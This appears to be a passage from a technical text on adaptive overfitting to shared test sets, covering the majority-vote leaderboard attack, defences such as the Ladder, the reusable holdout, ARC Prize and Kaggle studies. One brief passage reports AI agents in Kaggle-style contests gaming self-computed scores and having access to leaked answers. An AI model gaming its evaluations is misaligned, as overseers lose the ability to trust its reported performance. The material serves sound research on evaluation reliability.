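Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for d gives d = √( ln(40k) / (2n) ). With k = 400 and n = 10,000, all 400 scores are within about 2.2 percentage points of the truth with at least 95% probability. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so adding models barely widens the margin.

| Submissions (k) | Score of the majority vote, true accuracy 50% | Margin for k models fixed in advance |
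|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 56% | 2.2 points |
| 1,600 | 63% | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 79% | 2.5 points |

The second formula doesn't cover the attacker's entries, even though there are only 401 of them, because the last entry depends on the earlier scores. Each of the 400 lists could have scored above or below half, so the attacker could have ended up with any of 2⁴⁰⁰ final entries. A guarantee for the final entry has to cover all of them. Replacing k with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula gives a margin of about 12 points, well above the 6 points that the attack gains. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the error can grow like √(k/n) when entrants adapt to their scores, but only like √(log k / n) when they don't.

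Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which served as the leaderboard set. The attacker didn't know which labels were in that set. The final entry scored far better than chance on the leaderboard, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

Few entrants submit random answers, but ordinary development can have a similar effect. As Hardt notes in *The reusable holdout* (2015), teams revise their models in response to their scores. Some of the changes they keep will have raised the score only by luck, and these accumulate like the votes in the attack. The attack shows how large the inflation could get, but how much occurs in practice has to be measured.

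### Limiting submissions and rounding scores

The most common defence is a limit on the number of submissions. The worst-case inflation grows with the square root of that number, so an organiser has to cut submissions to a quarter to halve it. A limit also slows down honest entrants, who use the leaderboard to find out whether their ideas work. And it applies to accounts, so it protects the test only if the organiser can tell when several accounts belong to the same entrant.

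ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. The team once made more than 40 submissions in five days.

Baidu claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.8% and Microsoft's 4.94%, according to The Register (2015). With 100,000 test images, the standard error at that error rate is about 0.07 percentage points. The best-scoring of 200 equally good models with independent errors would have a measured error rate about 0.19 points below its true rate, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. One team's submissions share many errors, so selecting the luckiest one probably lowered the measured rate by less than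 this, but adapting the models to earlier scores could have lowered it further.

The organisers disqualified Baidu. Its internal inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and AIwire (2015) reports that the company dismissed a distinguished scientist from its Institute of Deep Learning.

Organisers still struggle to detect entrants who make repeated attempts through several accounts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent case from ToothFairy2, a contest on labelling structures in dental scans. The organisers counted only each team's latest submission, but noticed several accounts with identical scores on many classes and test cases, which independently trained models would almost never produce. They wrote to the account holders, received no reply and removed the duplicates.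 An entrant who had changed each submission slightly would have been harder to catch.

Organisers can also round the scores. In 2015, Kaggle typically rounded to five decimal places, which Blum and Hardt showed was far too fine to stop their attack. The attack works whenever the rounding error is no more than 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. For 10,000 questions, that is one percentage point.

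Rounding scores to whole percentage points would not weaken the attack. About 68% of the random lists would show a score of exactly 50%, and the attacker could discard them. The remaining 127 or so would have scored at least half a point above or below 50%. After the reversals, they would average about 50.8%, and a majority vote among them would score 57%. This is slightly better than before, because the discarded lists contributed mostly noise.

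Rounding to the nearest five points would stop this attack, since a random list's rounded score has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being anything other than 50%. But entrants could no longer tell whether a change had improved their model by two points. An attacker could also still start from a real model whose score is near a rounding boundary and watch which small changes push it across.

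### Reporting a score only when it is a clear improvement

Blum and Hardt proposed a different defence, called the Ladder. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and keeps a record of the entrant's best published score. The organiser scores each new submission privately. If it beats the record by more than η, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. If not, the entrant sees the old record again and learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

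This works because a record can rise only a limited number of times, however many submissions the entrant makes. With a five-point step, it can rise at most about 20 times between 0 and 100%. A list of the record-setting submissions and their scores therefore describes everything the entrant has seen. That list takes about (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits, where η is the step as a fraction (0.05 for five points) and k is the number of submissions. For a five-point step and a million submissions, this is under 600 bits, compared with a million bits if the organiser revealed whether each submission scored above or below half.

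Fewer possible histories mean fewer final entries for a guarantee to cover. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step size, the error is at most of the order of

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

with high probability. The error here is the largest difference, at any time, between the published record and the true accuracy of the best model so far. They also proved that no method can do better than the order of √(log k / n), even for models fixed in advance. The Ladder achieves its guarantee partly by promising less than an ordinary leaderboard does, since it gives no estimate for submissions that fail to set a record. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions.

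The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 10,000 questions and 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's explicit formula gives a 95% margin of about 16 points at the best step size, more than the 6 points the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The formula becomes useful with very many submissions. At a million submissions, the margin rises only to 19 points, while the attack would recover practically every answer on an ordinary leaderboard.

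The Ladder performs much better in experiments than its guarantee. In those experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the current best one question by question, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where n is the number of questions. This corresponds to a statistical test at roughly the 15% level, though they call it a heuristic because entrants choose their submissions after seeing earlier results.

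The version of the attack adapted to this leaderboard combined only the lists that had set a record. The resulting bias was no larger than luck would produce among the same number of random lists. The attacker has few lists to combine because records quickly become rare. In a sequence of 400 random scores, only six or seven on average exceed all the earlier ones.

Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder's ranking was close to Kaggle's, with only a few changes of position among the top ten. Entrants in that contest had overfitted little, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary ranking.

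Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, found that the Ladder can fail badly on small samples. They run medical contests, where data may be available for only a few hundred patients. In one simulation, they generated 120 cases with 1,000 measurements each. None of the measurements had any real connection to the outcome. They split the cases about equally into a training set, a leaderboard set and a final test set, which left about 40 cases for the leaderboard.

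The attacker began by submitting 1,000 models, each of which predicted the outcome from a single measurement. The leaderboard showed which model set the last record, so the attacker kept that model's measurement and submitted 999 models that each combined it with one of the others. The last record again showed which addition was best. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the attacker had a model with an error of about 0.4 on the leaderboard set. Its expected error on the final test set was about 1, no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

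This inflation is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theory, which gives almost no guarantee for a test set of 40 cases. It also depends on unlimited submissions, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues acknowledge, so a strict limit would have prevented it. But the Ladder was supposed to make such limits unnecessary, and it doesn't do so for small test sets.

Their remedy, LadderBoot, keeps the Ladder's rule but adds noise to the published scores. The organiser repeatedly draws random samples of the leaderboard cases, with replacement, and publishes the average score over these samples. The noise makes it harder to tell which small change helped. Averaging over more samples makes the score more precise, and so more useful to everybody, including attackers. In their experiments, LadderBoot resisted the attacks better than the Ladder.

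### The reusable holdout

Hardt's *The reusable holdout* describes a more general use of noise, which Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and four other computer scientists. A holdout is a set of examples that an analyst keeps back for testing. Analysts can query the holdout only through an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy. This property, which researchers first developed to protect personal data, requires that changing any single example has very little effect on the distribution of the algorithm's outputs. Analysts therefore learn almost nothing about any single example and have little opportunity to fit a model to its accidental features.

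In the best-known version, the algorithm compares a model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout. If the difference is below a slightly random threshold, it returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knew. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added. Analysts therefore learn about the holdout mainly when they have overfitted the training set, and each noisy holdout accuracy they receive uses up part of a fixed budget.

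Differential privacy suits repeated testing because the combined procedure stays private, though somewhat less so, when an analyst uses one private answer to choose the next question. Hardt says that the number of safe uses of a holdout protected this way grows roughly as the square of the number of examples in it, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many uses. The majority-vote attack shows that an ordinary holdout can fail after a number of adaptive uses roughly proportional to its size.

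The noise and the unspecified constants matter in practice, and a small holdout supports few uses. The version above also needs access to the training set and the model's performance on it, which is easy to arrange inside a company but difficult for an organiser who receives only lists of answers. Hardt recommends the Ladder for leaderboards because it has the narrower task of tracking the best score and does so more accurately. Blum and Hardt calculate that the Ladder's error bound is better than that of an earlier efficient algorithm for adaptive analysis once the number of submissions exceeds the cube root of the number of examples, or about 22 for 10,000 examples.

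### A final test set, and what ARC Prize changed

An organiser can avoid most of these difficulties by ranking entrants, as Netflix did, on a final test set whose scores they haven't seen, so that leaks from the leaderboard set don't affect the final ranking. If entrants submit their final models before seeing any results, the models don't depend on the final set, and the margin of error for k entries and n examples grows only with √(log k / n). It is 2.3 points for 1,000 entries and 10,000 examples. The winner's score is still slightly too high on average because the organiser picks the highest, but limiting each team to one or two final entries reduces this effect.

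Hiding a test set protects against overfitting only while the set remains unused. ARC-AGI, created by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Its first version had a private set of 100 puzzles, and four competitions between 2020 and 2024 showed entrants their scores on these same puzzles during the contest. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that entrants had received about 10,000 scores on this set and that this created "a significant risk of overfitting". The number may be higher, since the 2024 competition alone attracted 17,789 entries, though some may have produced no score.

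If the puzzles had been yes-or-no questions, 10,000 scores would have been more than enough to recover all 100 answers. ARC's answers are grids of up to 900 cells in ten colours, so random guesses almost always score zero and the majority-vote attack fails. Entrants could still tune their methods to the kinds of puzzle that seemed to be in the set.

A later comparison suggests that repeated attempts inflated scores only slightly. The 2024 winning team scored 53.5% on the private set and 56% on a separate hidden set of 100 puzzles, while the 2020 winner scored 20% and 17%. Each score has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so chance could explain both differences, but a test this small could not have revealed a modest amount of overfitting. The organisers also suspected that the sets differed in difficulty.

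Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2* a redesigned second version of the benchmark, with 120 "semi-private" puzzles for scores during the competition and another 120 private ones for the final ranking. To make the two sets comparable, they tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 people and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between sets.

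*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that each entry runs on the organisers' hardware without internet access and attempts both hidden sets in the same run. The paper gives only a semi-private score because the private results were pending. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in the 2025 competition, and that the winner scored 24% on the private set. On 120 puzzles, a score of 24% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A clean final set removes the bias from repeated attempts, but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from a small test.

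The organisers predicted in 2024 that two separate sets would eliminate the risk of overfitting to the private one. That holds for a single competition. If they reuse the same private puzzles after publishing the results, each year's final scores give entrants some information for the next, though far less than thousands of leaderboard scores would. Cioppa and colleagues recommend rotating the data, so that secret examples later become leaderboard examples and finally training examples, which means the organiser has to keep paying for new secret examples.

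A private test set can also be too similar to the public one. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours correctly in its reasoning, although their prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, and that this probably helped it solve the private puzzles because they were so similar to the public ones, though they could not say how much. For the next version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a small public set that deliberately leaves out some of what the private set tests. The organisers use a semi-private set to test models they can reach only through a company's servers, where questions might leak, and reserve the fully private set for the competition.

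## How much overfitting to shared test sets has been measured

Kaggle scored the 24,532 submissions to its Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge on a leaderboard set of 59,657 examples. With that many submissions, one attacker using the majority-vote attack would have gained about 20 percentage points if the examples had been yes-or-no questions. Among the best tenth of the real submissions, accuracy was only about one percentage point higher on the leaderboard set than on the final test set.

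The comparison comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019), the first large study of how much entrants overfit in practice. Several of the same researchers also rebuilt two famous image test sets that year. Both studies predate the language models that dominate benchmarking today, but they remain the main evidence that a shared test set can remain reliable despite heavy reuse.

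### Leaderboard scores against final scores

Kaggle divides a contest's test examples at random into a leaderboard set and a final test set, and entrants submit predictions for all of them without knowing which set each example belongs to. A model that hasn't adapted to the leaderboard set should therefore score about the same on both. Roelofs and colleagues used the difference between the two scores to estimate adaptive overfitting in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that Kaggle scored by accuracy.

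In 29 of the 34, the average difference between leaderboard and final scores was within about two points of zero, and the differences were spread roughly evenly on either side. Widespread overfitting would have pushed leaderboard scores above final scores.

A more sensitive test did find traces of overfitting. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random division of the test examples would produce a gap at least as large as the real one, given the submission's total number of errors. In three of the four biggest contests, large gaps were more common than expected by chance. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as expected from overfitting, because a first submission cannot depend on earlier scores. However, many entrants use the same software and make the same errors, which can also produce clusters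 of unusual gaps. And with 200,000 test examples, even a gap too small to matter is unlikely to arise by chance.

The other five contests had larger differences. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the division had not been properly random. Another used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the remaining three, at least one of the two sets had 209 examples or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably set all five aside, because a faulty division or a tiny test set can create a gap without any adaptation. But in theory, overfitting should be greatest on small test sets, so the reassuring result applies mainly to large ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, far more than SWE-bench Verified or the hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2 contain.

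The paper gives conflicting sizes for the test set in the contest with the most submissions (35,247). The main text lists 249,344 leaderboard examples, and the appendix lists 696. If 696 is right, the absence of a large gap is much more surprising.

The average gap can also be small when individual entrants have overfitted to the leaderboard. In a Kaggle contest on finding signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically. The team ranked first on the leaderboard but eighth in the final results. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a sharp peak in the team's leaderboard score that did not appear on the final test set.

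A fall in rank is weaker evidence without such an admission, because small random differences can reorder entries with close scores. *MS MARCO* (2021) took entries from a search-engine benchmark's public leaderboard, which used 5,793 queries, and tested them on 45 private ones. The leading entry came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric, but 45 queries are too few to tell overfitting from luck. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also uses Kaggle's data and warns that entrants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Part of its evidence comes from contests chosen because they had the largest gaps, so it shows that big gaps occur but not how often.

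### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests

CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. Researchers had tuned models against both for almost a decade, and nobody had kept back an unused test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues therefore built new test sets by repeating the original procedures, drawing images from the same sources and giving human labellers the original instructions. The new sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

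Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Shift on the bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
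| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Such a drop could have come from bad luck in drawing the new images, from adaptation to the old ones, or from a difference in difficulty. Luck accounts for about one point at most. The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy, but they should have lost the most if adaptation were the main cause, because their makers had seen the most earlier results. On average, a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test scored about 1.7 points higher on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points higher for ImageNet.

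Percentage points make this argument look stronger than it is, because a model at 98% gets few images near the edge of its ability and has little to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that allows for this. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and let the probability of a right answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

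accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising the average difficulty μ lowers the quantity inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table shows this shift, calculated from the published accuracies. On CIFAR-10 the shift is almost constant, so a single increase in difficulty explains both the 12.5-point drop of the weakest model and the 2.9-point drop of the strongest. On ImageNet it is slightly larger for the best model, which could reflect a point or two of overfitting or just a different spread of difficulty.

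More direct evidence came from two further versions of the new ImageNet test. Paid workers had judged whether each candidate image showed the object in question. In the main version, an average of 73% of workers had selected each image, close to the 71% for the original test. In the second version the average was 85%, and the typical drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. The third version used the images workers selected most often, with an average of 93%, and models typically scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three versions were equally new to the models and had correct labels, so the choice of images alone changed accuracy by 14 points.

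*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) later gave a reason why the main version was harder than its makers intended. A small group of workers gives only a rough estimate of how many people would select an image. An image that 60% of all workers would select has a 17% chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. If the pool of candidates contains many such images, some will seem clearer than they are, and the new test will be harder than its measured average suggests.

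Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount. Their results do rule out the more damaging possibility that years of apparent progress consisted of fitting one set of images. Zhang and colleagues later applied the same approach to language models with GSM1k, though the suspected cause of the drops in score there was test questions in the training data.

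### Why entrants overfitted so little

One explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their results, which cuts the inflation by more than a third under the formula for picking the best of many equally accurate models.

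Mania and colleagues calculated that, even without this effect, ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to score about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, with a 95% probability that every score is within one point of the truth, if the models' makers fixed them in advance. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Their guarantee for models that depend on earlier scores needs a further assumption about how similar all the possible models are.

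Language models probably still resemble each other, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same web text. This similarity limits how much luck affects the choice among them, but it doesn't help with contamination. If every model was trained on the same test answers, all their scores will be too high, but their ranking may not change. The ranking can change when exposure differs as much as it did between the ERNIE and DeepSeek base models.

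Overfitting to a test set is also harder when each question has more possible answers. An attacker who guesses at random among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so each score carries little information about the right answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that reaching a given amount of overfitting with m classes takes at least on the order of m times as many submissions as with two, as long as submissions are few compared with n/m, where n is the number of test examples. Their best attack on ImageNet started from a good model, considered only its most likely answers for each image, and gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. The majority-vote attack would gain about 10 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

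This protection still holds for tasks with open answers, such as writing a program. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, and weaker still when a good model has already narrowed the options to two. It applies only to answers that an entrant infers from scores, so having many classes doesn't help if the answers were in the model's training data.

A third explanation is that entrants rarely try to attack the test. Feldman and colleagues note that their attack is sophisticated enough that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry it out by accident. Recht and colleagues add that researchers may behave somewhat like the Ladder by building only on clear improvements, and that standard training methods produce a limited range of models.

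This explanation has held up least well over time. Companies will look for ways to improve their position when a ranking has commercial value, as Baidu did with extra accounts on ImageNet and Meta did with private variants on Chatbot Arena. Neither approach required random guessing or knowledge of the mathematics.

Developers also now let AI agents run the cycle of training, scoring and revising, and an agent can make far more attempts than a person. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on agents that enter Kaggle-style contests. These agents normally choose their final entry by its score on validation data, which are examples they hold back and reuse throughout their search. Choosing by the test score instead raised the rate of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is luck on the test set and would appear even without overfitting, but the paper also reports agents gaming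 the scores they calculate for themselves.

The setup around an agent can make overfitting easier. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the reports on failed cases included the correct answers, so an agent could have stored those answers in its program. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the answers and scored the final programs themselves on 107 recordings they had held back.

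Agents can make many attempts without overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) connects the small gap in ordinary research by agents to compression. As with the Ladder, a guarantee is stronger when a short description is enough to reproduce a model, and a program full of memorised answers needs a long one.

### Do private test sets stay useful for longer?

If hiding test data prevents overfitting, we might expect private benchmarks to keep distinguishing the best models for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested this on 60 text benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest level reached and too close together to tell apart.

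To measure saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and divide the difference by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

Because test sizes varied so much, the researchers replaced n with its square root in this formula's standard error, which treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model on such a test scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000 questions, it would be practically zero. Switching to the full size kept the 60 benchmarks in largely the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation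 bands. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues first hypothesised that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones with held-out test sets. They compared the saturation index for the two groups, which were of similar age, and found no statistically meaningful difference. They then used a regression to predict the index from age, test size, popularity, public or private access and several other properties. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, while access had no reliable effect. They reject the hypothesis and conclude that organisers should not rely on secrecy alone.

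The advice is sound, but "reject" is too strong, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because when 29 of 60 benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The index contains more information than this simple count, but four cases still cannot show that secrecy has no effect.

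The effect of test size is also partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. The increase with age, from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, was not statistically significant on its own.

More fundamentally, saturation does not measure overfitting. The top models may score alike because they have all mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues stress would be good news. A private test of school arithmetic would saturate today even if no developer had ever seen a question. Conversely, a contaminated benchmark can look unsaturated if some models have memorised more of it than others. The study therefore gives no reason to think that private tests fail to prevent overfitting, and suggests only that scores may bunch together even without it.

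They recommend larger tests and regular replacement of questions, though replacement has limits. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that Hardt's group proved progress can stall after a few rounds when organisers keep adding examples chosen to defeat the current models.

### Hardt's defence of shared benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop both the majority-vote attack and the Ladder, has since become a prominent defender of what benchmarks achieved. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and that scores transfer poorly to the real world. But he argues that competition on shared tests still drove real progress, and that science should explain why. Princeton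 University Press published his book of the same name on 6 October 2026 (Ingram Academic, 2026).

His explanation is that rankings are reliable even when scores are not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. His group tested this with ImageNot, a dataset with the same size and number of classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. They filled it with images from a noisy web crawl, selected only by caption similarity. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

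Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already objected, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, to developers presenting a few benchmarks as measures of general abilities such as "visual understanding". Any dataset is specific and finite, so it cannot cover everything such a phrase means. Agreement between ImageNet and ImageNot doesn't answer this objection. Both test whether a model can sort photographs into 1,000 classes, so the agreement shows that the ranking was not peculiar to one set of photographs, but not that it measured understanding.

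The ImageNot experiment has a more important limit for shared test sets. Hardt's group retrained every design on the same new data, so they compared methods of building models. People choosing a language model compare finished products, each trained on different and mostly secret data. Hardt accepts that this difference matters, since a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before scoring it, so that all are equally prepared. An organiser can do that only with models it can train, which excludes many commercial ones. He also reports that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strongest. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he now considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

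His historical case is persuasive for image models trained on a common training set, but it gives little support for leaving test answers on the web now that developers train on web data.

### What each kind of study can detect

The Kaggle method would miss the problem that now causes the most concern, which is language models training on test data. A model trained on a contest's whole test file, with answers, would score higher on both the leaderboard set and the final test set, so the gap between them would stay near zero. Sculley and colleagues found that major language models have learned standard Kaggle test data in detail, so repeating the 2019 study today could find no gap even if the scores were badly inflated. Roelofs and colleagues also had to assume that few entrants adapted their models to the final test set's unlabelled inputs, which Kaggle gives to entrants.

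| Kind of study | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing leaderboard and final scores | Adaptation to the leaderboard set | Exposure to both sets |
| Rebuilding a test | Overfitting or memorisation that affects some models more than others | An equal gain for every model, which looks like a harder test |
| Retraining designs on a different dataset | Whether a ranking of designs depends on one dataset | What a finished model saw in training |
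| Surveying saturation | Whether a benchmark still separates the top models | Why their scores are so close |

An organiser could avoid the uncertainty about difficulty that affects rebuilt tests by collecting one large sample at the start, dividing it at random, releasing one half and withholding the other for several years. Any later gap between scores on the two halves, beyond chance, would have to come from exposure or adaptation to the released half. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

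## How competitions divide training, testing and scoring into phases

An organiser who plans a competition can create a reserve of this kind from the start, by deciding when entrants see each part of the data and when their models have to stop changing. A phase is a period of a competition with its own rules on which data are visible and what entrants may submit. Platforms merge, skip or rename phases, but most competitions follow roughly this sequence:

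| Phase | What entrants can see | What they may submit | Feedback | Abuse it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The training set, and sometimes leaderboard questions without answers | Predictions or models, many times | Leaderboard scores | Tuning on the final test set, since entrants have somewhere else to tune |
| Sanity check | A few practice cases | A packaged model | Error messages | Probing hidden data under the pretext of debugging |
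| Freeze | Nothing new | The final model, code and settings | A receipt | Changing the model after seeing the final test |
| Final test | Nothing, or test questions without answers | The frozen model or its predictions, once or a few times | Ideally none until the ranking | Choosing a model by its final score |
| Release | The ranking, and often the test data and winning code | Code and a description of the method | The result of the organiser's checks | Breaking rules in ways that a score doesn't reveal |

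### From development to release

Facebook's Image Similarity Challenge of 2021 went through most of these phases. Entrants had to recognise edited copies of pictures, such as a cropped photograph or one pasted into another image. The data included a million reference images, a million training images and 50,000 query images, some of them edited copies of reference images (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, 2022). During development, entrants had the answers for half of the queries and could get scores on all of them from DrivenData, which ran the contest. DrivenData's *Image Similarity Challenge* (2021) pointed out to entrants that leaderboard scores therefore partly reflected answers they already had. Development scores had no effect on the final result under the official rules (DrivenData, *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*).

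*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (2021) required entrants to submit their code by the end of 19 October. On 26 October they received 50,000 new queries without answers, and they had 48 hours to run their models and submit up to three sets of results. DrivenData prohibited labelling the new queries by hand, retraining the model, and using information from one query to answer another. Entrants ran their models on their own computers, where the organisers could not watch them, so the organisers set aside November to check that the code from October reproduced the results.

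The organisers had also added new kinds of edit to the final queries, because people who copy images keep finding new ways to alter them. One kind changed the pixels to mislead a particular image-recognition model. Papakipos and colleagues found these attacks relatively harmless overall, though a few entries were very sensitive to attacks based on a model called DINO. Because of the new edits, the final score measured something slightly different from the development score, so a drop between the two would not have been a sign of overfitting.

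Facebook's entrants ran their own models and needed no sanity check. The check matters when the organiser runs the models and entrants submit a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Grand Challenge's *Create Phases*, advice to organisers from a platform for medical contests, strongly recommends a trial phase on a small subset of data because entrants often need several attempts to get a container working. DrivenData's *Code submission format* describes a trial on eight audio clips from the training set. Entrants already have those clips, so they can't learn anything new from the error logs. If they had to debug on the hidden test data instead, every log could leak information about it.

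UNICORN Challenge's *Challenge Phases* describes a 2025 contest for general-purpose medical models that had all of these stages. Entrants built and tested their containers on their own computers, passed a sanity check, and then submitted up to six algorithms per task for scores on a hidden validation set. They could use those scores to choose one algorithm for the final test, which the platform ran once. The validation and test phases closed on the same day, so there was no common freeze date. Each team's model was frozen when the team entered it for the test, which is sufficient if the test runs only once. On image tasks, however, entrants could rerun an algorithm with a different adaptor, the component that fits a general model to a particular task, without the rerun counting towards the limit of six.

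Organisers also differ in what they reveal during the final test. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for one contest admitted the top 15 entrants in each track, let them submit three times and counted their best result. Entrants saw their scores but not the rankings. AIcrowd allowed three attempts so that entrants could recover from bugs, but they could also have used them to try three models. The best of three equally good models scores about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. AIcrowd kept that error small by running each agent on 4,096 episodes. EEG2025's *Timeline*, for a contest on recordings of brain activity, set a daily submission limit for a final phase of 47 days and promised the final scores only after the deadline. The delay matters more than the limit, because even one scored attempt a day would have allowed 47 rounds of adjustment.

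Releasing entrants' code lets outsiders look for mistakes that the organiser missed, but it depends on entrants cooperating. In one track of the Image Similarity Challenge, the best-performing team neither released its code nor described its method, so nobody else can examine how it got its score. Checking can also be slow. When the organisers of a 2014 Kaggle contest on mapping connections between neurons reran the winner's code on a desktop computer, it took 30 hours for each dataset, according to *KAGGLE (leaderboard results)*.

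### What has to stop changing

Competitions differ most in their freeze rules. MAFAT, the research directorate of Israel's defence ministry, ran two of the contests below, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran one on Kaggle.

| Contest | What entrants had to fix before the final test | Who ran the model | What the organiser could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA haemorrhage, 2019 | The model or its full training code | Entrants | The uploaded model or code |
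| MAFAT Radar, 2020 | Nothing | Entrants | Nothing |
| Image Similarity, 2021 | The code | Entrants | The code, but not the trained model |
| MAFAT WiFi, 2022 | The model, code and settings | The organiser | The model from the public stage |
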